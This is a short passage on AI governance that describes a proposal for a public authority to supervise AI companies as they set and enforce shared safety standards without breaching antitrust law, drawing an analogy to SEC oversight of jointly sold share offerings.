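*With AI, we need both competition and safety* (Wheeler and Levin, 2024) had proposed a way for companies to cooperate without forming a cartel. A public authority would supervise them as they developed safety standards, then monitor their compliance. Companies could still compete by exceeding the standards. American securities law already works partly on this principle. In 2007 the Supreme Court threw out an antitrust suit against investment banks that had jointly sold new shares, largely because the Securities and Exchange Commission had the authority to supervise that conduct and was using it. AI companies that want to bind one another to a slowdown would need a similar supervisor, and Congress would have to create one or give the job to an existing agency.
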